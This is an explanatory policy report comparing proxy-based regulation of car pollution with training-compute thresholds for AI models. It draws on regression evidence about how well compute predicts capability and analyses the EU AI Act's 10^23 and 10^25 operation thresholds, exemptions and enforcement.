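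A second proxy helped much more than a better rate:

| Fuel tax in the simulation | Share of the loss remaining |
|---|---|
| Same rate for every vehicle | 70% |
| Rate varies by county | 65% |
| Rate varies by the vehicle's age | 34% |
| Rate varies by county and age | 27% |

As with registration fees, age helps to identify the few vehicles that do most of the damage. Removing those vehicles also helps, because with the dirtiest quarter off the road, the best uniform tax would eliminate 58% of the loss from the remaining vehicles.

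An earlier study was more favourable to fuel taxes. Fullerton and West (2010), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, simulated the choices of 1,261 car owners from a 1994 spending survey. A tax of 29 cents a gallon achieved 62% of the gain from an ideal emissions tax. Adding the best charges or subsidies for engine size and newness raised this to 71%, and nearly all of the increase came from subsidising newer cars.

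The gap between 62% and less than a third probably has to do with how the researchers measured pollution. Fullerton and West had test results for only 342 vehicles, so they used a regression to predict emissions from engine size and age, and treated the predictions as actual emissions. The regression explained 64% of the variation in the logarithm of emissions. In their model, two cars with the same engine size and age pollute equally, even if one has a broken catalytic converter. Knittel and Sandler had tests of the individual vehicles, so their estimate deserves more weight. A study that estimates harm from a product's visible features will tend to make a charge on those features, or on something closely related to them, look better than it is.

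Fullerton and West still show the benefit of a well-aimed charge. Their ideal tax cut emissions by 43%, compared with 29% under the fuel tax, yet people drove about 8% more under the ideal tax. It mainly discouraged driving in dirty cars, so owners of clean ones could drive more.

Governments have had more success with local pollution by measuring it when a car is new. Exhaust standards limit how many grams of each pollutant a car may emit per mile in a test. According to Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, emissions per mile from new US vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since the standards began in the 1960s, and the standards caused at least half of the decline. They estimate that the benefits of the rules introduced in 2004 were 10 to 15 times the costs. The standards limit the pollutant itself, though they don't account for how far a car is driven and do little about old cars.

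### Making a car heavier to pass

Many fuel economy standards set easier targets for heavier or larger cars. Under Japan's rules, the target falls in steps, called notches, as a car's weight increases, so a car just above a notch has a noticeably easier target than one just below it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuel economy rule requires cars under 1,500 kg to travel at least 16 km per litre and all other cars at least 14 km. A 1,490 kg car that travels 15 km per litre fails. Its maker can make it comply by improving the engine or by adding 10 kg, even though the extra weight makes the car burn slightly more fuel.

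Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, tested whether carmakers did this. If makers ignored the steps, the number of cars should change smoothly with weight. If they responded, there should be a surplus just above each step and a shortage below it, which economists call bunching. The surplus shows how many cars the makers moved, and the shortage shows roughly where those cars came from. Ito and Sallee found large distortions of this kind, and the rules had made vehicles heavier. Extra weight also makes a car more dangerous to other people in a crash, as they note in an earlier version of the paper, so the steps added to a harm that the rules weren't about.

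The two economists also studied a Japanese incentive that carmakers could earn by meeting a fuel economy target that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. A carmaker could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight, or both. The economists used records of successive redesigns of the same models to compare the incentive's costs with its benefits.

Easier targets for heavier cars have benefits, because a single target for all cars would be very expensive for makers of large ones. Ito and Sallee explain that such targets can spread the burden more fairly and lower the total cost of saving fuel, by bringing the cost of saving one more unit closer to equal across firms. A target that eases smoothly with weight, rather than in steps, could keep much of this benefit. It would remove the sudden reward for adding a few kilograms, but a heavier car would still get an easier target.

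Since 2012, the United States has set emissions targets by vehicle footprint, with looser targets for larger vehicles. Davis and Knittel point out that this gives buyers no reason to choose a smaller vehicle. In 2012 the Mini Cooper, one of the smallest cars on the market, had a target of 244 grams of CO2 per mile but emitted 296, so it counted against its maker.

The US rules also have a notch, because trucks get easier targets than cars of the same footprint. Carmakers therefore try to have vehicles classified as trucks. In the early 2000s, when trucks had to meet their own fuel economy average, Chrysler wanted to sell more of its profitable Ram pickups, but its trucks were already close to the minimum. It brought out the PT Cruiser, which looked like a car but used a truck platform. This raised the average fuel economy of Chrysler's trucks and let it sell more pickups.

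Fuel economy rules sometimes rewarded carmakers for a feature that drivers might never use. Until 2015, US regulators assumed that a vehicle able to run on E85, a mostly ethanol fuel, would do so half the time, and they counted the ethanol as carbon-free. Carmakers offered more than 100 such models for 2014, although many buyers lived where few filling stations sold E85.

### Who pays under standards and carbon taxes

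A fuel economy standard raises no money for the government, but it still works like a tax on some cars and a subsidy for others. A carmaker that sells a car above its target has to sell more cars below theirs, or buy permits from another company. This makes thirsty cars more expensive and economical ones cheaper. Davis and Knittel show that the hidden tax on a car is:

**(Emissions per mile − target) × assumed lifetime miles × permit price**

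The rules assume that every car travels 150,922 miles. Over that distance, the 2012 Mini Cooper's 52 grams per mile above its target come to about 7.8 tonnes, which makes the hidden tax about $314 at a permit price of $40 a tonne. A carbon tax at the same rate would cost the car's owners nearly $1,800, because it would apply to all 296 grams the car emits per mile. Owners who drove less would pay less. The standard leaves driving too cheap, and cars too cheap on average. Davis and Knittel cite studies that find it costs three to six times as much as a carbon tax.

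Whether it is also less fair depends on what happens to the tax revenue. Green, Knittel and Saraf (2020), in *Emission Inequities*, estimated household carbon footprints in about 80,000 US neighbourhoods. Households in the poorest tenth were responsible for 15.25 tonnes of CO2 a year, and those in the richest tenth for 22 tonnes. Before people change their behaviour, a tax of $100 a tonne would therefore cost the poorer households about $1,525 a year and the richer ones $2,200. The poorer households would pay a much larger share of their income, but they would get back more than they paid if the government divided the revenue equally.

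Green and colleagues find that carbon taxes are progressive, meaning easier on the poor relative to their income, in every version they model except the one that doesn't return the revenue. The standards are regressive and raise no revenue that could offset this. Both policies also affect regions unequally. Rural households emit about 21 tonnes, compared with 19 for urban ones, so an equal dividend would move money from the countryside and the Midwest to coastal cities. Under a tax, a government could offset this by paying rural households a larger dividend, but a standard raises no revenue to fund one.

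Fuel economy standards can be hard on the poor. A 2013 study by Jacobsen, which Davis and Knittel summarise, found that low-income households lost three times as much from US standards, as a share of income, as high-income households did. One reason is that poorer people mostly buy used cars, which become more expensive when a standard raises the price of new ones.

Davis and Knittel, however, found in a preliminary draft that US standards were mildly progressive. They estimated that standards were harder on the poor than a carbon tax with equal dividends, but easier on them than a carbon tax if the government kept the revenue or used it to cut taxes on wages. They assumed that buyers wouldn't change which cars they chose, which is a serious limitation because standards are meant to change those choices.

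Zhao and Mattauch (2022), in *When standards have better distributional consequences than carbon taxes*, try to explain why the findings conflict. Earlier theory held that a standard would favour richer people because they buy more efficient equipment, as they do with LED lights. But richer people also want space and acceleration in their cars, which make efficiency harder to achieve. If that preference is strong enough, they end up with less efficient cars and pay more of the hidden tax. Zhao and Mattauch find such a preference in US data. A simulation of Chinese transport, where richer households also own more cars and drive further, supports the same conclusion. In both cases, the standard is fairer than a carbon tax only if the government doesn't return the tax revenue mainly to poorer households.

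The strongest fairness argument for standards is that voters may not trust a government to keep paying an equal dividend, even though the dividend would usually be better for the poor. Zhao and Mattauch cite evidence that people often judge a carbon tax by its immediate effect on their budget and doubt that complicated compensation will follow.

Charging drivers for the actual harm from local pollution could cost most people less than a fuel tax, even without a dividend. The American Economic Association's *The unequal burden of a gasoline tax* (2019) describes Knittel and Sandler's comparison of the best uniform fuel tax with a charge on each vehicle's own emissions. Most households, rich and poor, would pay a smaller share of their income under the emissions charge, because the fuel tax has to be high enough to deter use of the most polluting vehicles, which most people don't own. The poorest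 tenth would save the most, although their vehicles tend to be dirtier than average.

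## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

How well training compute predicts what a model can do depends on which models one compares. Compute explains most of the progress of the best models over several years, but less than half of the variation among models in general. It is probably a poor guide to which of a single year's leading models is the most capable. Economists asked a similar question about fuel economy ratings, using R-squared to measure how much it matters that the ratings leave out how far a car travels.

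### 809 language models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It calculates compute with the usual formula and measures capability by the score, corrected for lucky guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Its regression relates the log-odds of a right answer to the logarithm of compute, the release period and the developer.

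Training compute explains 32% of the variation in the full sample. Developer and release period account for another 21%, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which averages the R-squared each factor adds over every possible order of adding the factors. A regression on compute alone could give a different figure, but not one above the full regression's R-squared, which is 0.53 for all models and 0.64 for the major developers.

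The regression also estimates the effect of more compute. The last column below applies that estimate to a model that starts with a 30% score and gets ten times the compute, with developer and release period held fixed.

| Models compared | Number | R-squared of the full regression | Score after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.53 | 49% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.64 | 51% |
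| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 0.68 | 56% |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.61 | 41% |

Extra compute buys much less among the larger models, which are the ones that thresholds target.

Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues find that models at the 90th percentile turn compute into test scores 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On a difficult mathematics test, the gap is 186-fold. Safety laws address particular skills, such as breaking into networks. If efficiency varies as much for those skills as it does for mathematics, compute will predict them less well than it predicts a broad exam score.

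The data have two weaknesses. Developers of large proprietary models rarely publish parameter and token counts, so the economists used outside estimates for 16 models. Dropping those models didn't change the pattern. The economists also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding the ten reasoning models they had didn't change the decomposition, but ten models are too few to show how well compute predicts capability now that reasoning models lead the field.

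### The frontier over time and in one year

The same paper reports that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. This figure is the share of a single top model's score attributed to compute, not an R-squared. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part.

Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, if the outside estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. In the regression, that growth accounted for a gain of 2.9 points of log-odds, more than the total improvement of 2.5. Better methods added about 1 point, and GPT-4.5's relatively inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3. So compute explains very well why the best model of early 2025 beat the best model of 2023.

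Compute can predict capability well across a wide range of models and still rank the leading models of one year poorly, because those models differ much less in compute. Suppose that compute explains 45% of the variation among models whose compute spans a factor of 1,000, and that a regulator looks only at models spanning a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, the spread is a third as wide, so its variance is a ninth as large. Compute's contribution falls from 45 parts to 5 while the other 55 parts stay the same, so compute now explains 5/60 of the variation, or about 8%. These numbers are invented, and some of the other variation would shrink too, but compute generally explains less of the variation when its range is narrower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, similarly warns that correlations between benchmarks depend on the range of models tested, because capability rises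 with both compute and release date.

### A capability index that ignores compute

A single exam is a narrow measure, and strong models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

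**Expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

S is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common. The calculation doesn't use compute or release date, which makes the index a fair way to test how well compute predicts capability.

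On the paper's original scale, frontier models improved by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65, a gap of about a year's progress. Yet GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training. A rule that ranked the two models by compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above the higher-scoring GPT-5.

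The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the published index, which uses a different scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a similar split on three of four measures and no acceleration on the fourth. Companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer over the same few months, so it's impossible to tell from the trend how much each contributed.

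A single number also doesn't show how models differ in particular skills. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but lower in software engineering. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, but the lowest was 0.46, even though each benchmark is used to calculate the index.

### Why the link has loosened

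In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated in a joint 2025 article that this stage took up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. They considered compute a reasonable proxy for capability at that time, but thought the proxy had been getting worse.

**Better algorithms and data.** Much of the gain in compute efficiency probably comes from data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argued in February 2026. Developers now filter their training text heavily and write some of it to teach the skills they want. Some improvements also work better at larger scale. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A small developer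 may therefore gain less from a new method than a large one does.

After pre-training, developers can reward a model for solving problems in mathematics or programming, which teaches it to reason in steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48% of the questions on a PhD-level science exam, and o1, which probably builds on it, answered 77%. Epoch AI and its collaborators think this reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% with reasoning training that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

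A compute threshold usually counts the operations used in reasoning training, but it gives them the same weight as any others. A model may therefore become much more capable while its total compute rises by only a tenth. In 2025, developers were increasing the compute used for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, so its share of the total was growing quickly.

**Compute spent when the model is used.** A model can perform better without more training if it reasons for longer, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes many attempts. Part of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that extra compute at the time of use is often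 more efficient for tasks a model can already solve, but that further reinforcement learning can make new tasks possible that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved before. Tools such as web search or a coding environment can also raise performance without adding to training compute.

**Learning from another model's outputs.** The European Commission's method of counting compute excludes the training of a distilled model's parent from the distilled model's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the parent. A similar gap arises when one model generates training text for another. GPT-4o, a stronger model than Microsoft's phi-4, generated such text for it, using compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute.

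Mertens and colleagues rate Microsoft about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers, but DeepSeek only 2.3 times. This odd gap may be partly because Microsoft benefited from computation done by other companies' models, which was not counted in its own totals.

### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose that a legislature chooses 10^25 operations because models trained with that much compute have just become able to do something dangerous. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

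**Compute needed = 10^25 ÷ g^t**

The drift depends almost entirely on *g*. Published estimates of *g* range from 1.1 to 300, mostly because developers disclose so little about their training runs. Epoch AI's February article gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after 1 year | Compute needed after 3 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
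|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 | 7 months |

The last row can't hold for long, because a single A100 chip running at its rated speed could perform 8 × 10^19 operations in about three days.

Several estimates are close to the second row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These work out to about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. The regression by Mertens and colleagues implies a little over 3-fold, since matching a score from early 2023 took 7.5 times less compute by late 2024.

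Those figures describe the average model, but a single unusually efficient model can make a threshold fail. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, modest score. The compute it needed fell 50-fold over the period, and 8,000-fold once they included small developers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, uses a similar approach across many levels of capability. A commenter on LessWrong, where it was also posted, objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

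The objection is good if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. It matters less to a legislature, which has to worry about how cheaply the next developer can copy a capability after it first appears in some model, efficient or not.

All of this assumes that the law targets a fixed level of danger, which would require lowering the threshold over time. A law meant to cover only the leading models would instead have to keep raising it. Epoch AI and its collaborators estimate that pre-training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. If the threshold started at the compute used by a leading model, then at fourfold growth a leading model would use 64 times that amount after three years, and many unremarkable models would have crossed the threshold.

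### The falling price of a given score

The cost of running a model that performs at a given level is falling even faster than the training compute needed to reach that level, by most estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Roodman and Bye estimated that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

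Putting 13 into the drift formula would be a mistake, because the price of running a model also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, which anyone can download and run, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain was about 3-fold a year.

The 13-fold figure applies more directly to compute used when a model is run. If an attack requires so much reasoning that each attempt costs $1,000, few people will try it. At Roodman and Bye's rate, the same attempt would cost about $77 a year later and $6 a year after that, without any change in training compute.

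Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. After adjusting for quality, the price of AI services only about halved each year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Zhu's index tracks prices across the market, but someone who wants one dangerous capability can choose the cheapest model that has it. Roodman and Bye's measure is closer to the price that person would pay.

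Zhu also tested how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total decline of 0.73. Estimates of how fast a compute threshold drifts also rely on benchmark scores, and they could be just as sensitive to which benchmarks are used.

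### From capability to harm

Even a perfect prediction of capability would leave a law some way from its target. Suppose that compute explains 90% of the variation in capability, that capability explains 50% of the variation in harm, and that compute affects harm only by making models more capable. If both relationships are linear and their errors are independent, half of the variation in harm comes from capability, and 90% of that half traces back to compute:

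**0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45**

Compute then explains 45% of the variation in harm. R-squared values multiply in the same way as correlations, because with one explanatory variable R-squared is the square of the correlation.

The 0.9 is high. Mertens and colleagues report shares of 32% for all models and 45% for major developers, which would make the product 0.16 or about 0.23. The invented 8% for leading models of a single year would make it 0.04.

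If a regulator measured capability directly with an accurate test, the share of harm explained would rise to 0.5 in each of these cases. That is only slightly higher than 0.45, but it is about three times 0.16 and more than twelve times 0.04. Testing therefore helps most among models trained with similar amounts of compute, where compute predicts capability least well.

The 0.5 is a guess. Serious harms are so rare that there is no good estimate of how much of their variation a model's capability explains. Less serious harms, such as fraud, are common enough to count, but they depend heavily on who uses a model and for what.

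Compute may also affect harm in ways other than through capability, in which case the simple product is wrong. A company that can afford a huge training run can also afford a safety team, which would make its models less harmful than one would expect from their capability. It probably also has more users, which creates more chances for something to go wrong. Even the right R-squared would not measure the benefit of a compute law the way it did for a car tax, because compute laws set thresholds.

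### The case for compute and the case against it

The main arguments about compute thresholds date from 2024, before reasoning models existed. That year, Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a regulator's attention, because it is easy to measure, roughly known before training starts and open to outside checks. A regulator can therefore act before a dangerous model exists, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities or count its users until later. They also thought a compute threshold would be hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute usually ends up with a weaker model.

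Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold is likely to miss the risks it is meant to catch. As *Beyond Training* summarises the essay, more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and some dangerous abilities emerge only from the way people use a model.

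Evidence since then supports Hooker's view that the relationship between training compute and capability changes quickly. Reasoning models arrived within months of the essay, and GPT-5 outperformed a predecessor that had used more compute. This evidence also weakens Heim and Koessler's point about evasion, because a developer can now cut training compute and recover much of the lost ability through distillation or longer reasoning. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists four ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an already trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model is run.

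The practical advantages that Heim and Koessler claimed for compute have held up better. Compute is still the only one of these measures that a regulator can have before training begins. They also wanted it used only as a first filter, with a regularly updated threshold, so much of Hooker's criticism applies less to their proposal than to laws that attach heavy duties to a fixed threshold.

Later writers mostly accept compute as a filter but disagree about how much else regulators should use with it. Pistillo and colleagues want to add capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues set out how the EU could define, measure and update its threshold, but treat compute used when running a model as an open problem. Epoch AI and its co-writers expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. But they warn that the operations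 regulators count may account for a shrinking share of a model's capability, so a threshold could eventually fail even to identify the leaders.

A compute threshold can still work as a filter when R-squared is low, as long as few dangerous models fall below it. None of the statistics above directly measures how many do, but they suggest that the first model to gain a new ability will usually be large, and that much smaller models will follow within a few years. The threshold is therefore more useful for finding new dangers than for containing old ones. Updating it by formula won't fix this while estimates of *g* range from 1.1 to 300. A regulator could learn more by regularly testing a sample of models below the threshold.

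## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models face its heaviest safety duties. In theory, the Act can correct for over-coverage because companies can contest the result, and for under-coverage because the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

### Two thresholds and their duties

The Act's rules for AI models apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The legal definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

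Meeting these two conditions only indicates that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech meets both, but it isn't general-purpose because it performs only one task. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission chose 10^23 operations as typical of models with about a billion parameters, the size that the Act's preamble mentions. Among the examples behind this choice, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, which is below the threshold. One with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text.

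The higher threshold is in Article 51. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model falls into a stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* lists the large-scale risks in question: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

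| What triggers the duties | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market (indicated by 10^23 operations) | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data; appoint an EU representative if based elsewhere |
| Systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) | All of the above, and notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain adequate cybersecurity |
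| Modifying another company's model with more than a third of its original training compute | Take on the duties of a provider, with the documentation and copyright duties limited to the modification |

Crossing 10^25 operations adds more duties for the developer of a free, open-source model than for the developer of a commercial one. Below the threshold, the open-source developer needs only the copyright policy and the training data summary, and doesn't have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative. Above it, the developer loses that exemption and also takes on the safety duties.

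A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

### Arguing that a model is not dangerous

The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains how a company can contest the presumption. The company submits its arguments with its notification and has to supply the evidence for them. It can use benchmark results, or forecasts of those results if training is still under way. Safety measures don't count, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need managing. The company must carry out all the duties while it waits for a decision.

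A company seeking an exception would usually argue that its model can't match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to change as models improve. The Act is therefore a law about leading models, so its threshold should rise as training runs grow. If it doesn't, a growing number of companies with unremarkable models will have to ask for an exception.

A company that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

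The procedure is less helpful for a model that was among the best when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. If the Commission individually designated a model, Article 52 lets the developer request a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new reasons. The article sets out no equivalent procedure for models that entered the class by crossing the compute threshold.

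### Adding models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model of any size as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel has 60 members, whose expertise includes capability testing, cyberattacks and measuring compute.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. The first ones in Prighter's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and training compute, which are proxies too. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, from the Act's preamble, mentions others that are closer to the potential harm, such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission has also advised that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks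 with little supervision.

Some of these criteria, such as the number of users, cover things that training compute leaves out, but the Commission has to notice a model before it can apply them. A model that matches the leading ones with less than 10^25 operations of training compute already belongs to the systemic-risk class, because the class depends on capability. Until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, though, only the compute threshold and the rule on modifications oblige a company to notify it, so the Commission may never hear from the company behind such a model.

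It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model using these criteria. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to protections for trade secrets. Without a record of designations and successful challenges, outsiders can't tell how much the Act's two corrections have changed which models are classified as systemic-risk.

### The one-third rule for modified models

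Many companies adapt models that others trained. If each became responsible for the whole model, a small firm that adjusted a large one for customer service would face the same duties as the original developer. The Commission's guidelines therefore treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They treat the use of more than a third of the original training compute as the sign of such a change.

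If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, another company would have to use more than 10^25 to modify it before becoming the provider. If that company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other models. The rule uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A single fixed number would therefore be stricter for companies that modify large models.

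The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. But that fraction may be too high to catch some of the changes that matter most. The reasoning training that gave DeepSeek's R1-Zero most of its skill at competition mathematics used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had done that training on DeepSeek's model, the compute it used would have been below one-third. The Commission could still apply its underlying test of whether the model had changed significantly, because the fraction is only an indication.

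### The numbers in 2026

Neither threshold had changed by mid-2026. The European Commission's published text of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10^25. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page still uses 10^23 for general-purpose models.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the higher threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the threshold, while more efficient hardware is an argument for raising it, because it lets more developers afford 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the test. For such changes, it can draw on JRC (2025), in which its own research centre lists expert reports on compute thresholds and on other ways to categorise models.

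In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies". Later counts of models above 10^25 operations disagree. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025, but Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, reports that Epoch AI's April 2026 data contained 12 notable models above the line. Twelve is probably far too low as a total, and may reflect a narrower selection of models.

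*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI found that developers announced roughly two such models a month in 2024. At that pace, the total would rise from 30 models in June 2025 to about 66 by December 2026 and 114 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range. Kumar and Manning expected the pace to increase because each year more developers can afford training runs of that size.

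They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. This rule would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed number does, because the Act defines them relative to the most advanced models. But it would stop covering a model once much larger ones appeared, even if the model was still dangerous. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

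### DeepSeek below the line, Llama above it

Classifying models by the threshold can overestimate or underestimate their capability, as two well-known models show. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Both companies published enough information to calculate training compute with the usual formula. The scores below come from DeepSeek's technical report on V3.

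| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active on each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| Score on MATH-500, a mathematics test | 90.2% | 73.8% |
| Above 10^25 operations | No | Yes |

Llama took more than 11 times as much compute but scored lower on both tests, so if the threshold is meant to identify the more capable model, it identifies the wrong one here.

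R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, was a more serious omission. Its reported scores in January 2025 were close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models. If its reasoning training took about as much compute as R1-Zero's, the total was roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. That is well under half the threshold, so even the 30% error that the Commission allows couldn't have put R1 over it. R1 arguably met the Act's standard for systemic risk, which is to match the most advanced models of the time, but its compute didn't trigger the presumption.

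The Act uses 10^25 operations to identify highly capable models, and the comparison shows that this threshold can miss them. Academic scores don't measure hazard, so the comparison doesn't show that V3 or R1 was more dangerous than Llama.

The Act's timetable has postponed the consequences for both companies. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. By then, Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old. If the purpose is to watch the leading models, making Meta carry out the full set of safety duties for it would clearly be over-coverage. This would not necessarily cost Meta much, because many of the procedures a company sets up for one model will serve for its others.

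### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how these powers work. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access the company's own employees have. The Commission may also tell the company to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the evaluation. If there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

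This means that, once a model is within its reach, the Commission can test it directly, so compute works partly as a filter here.

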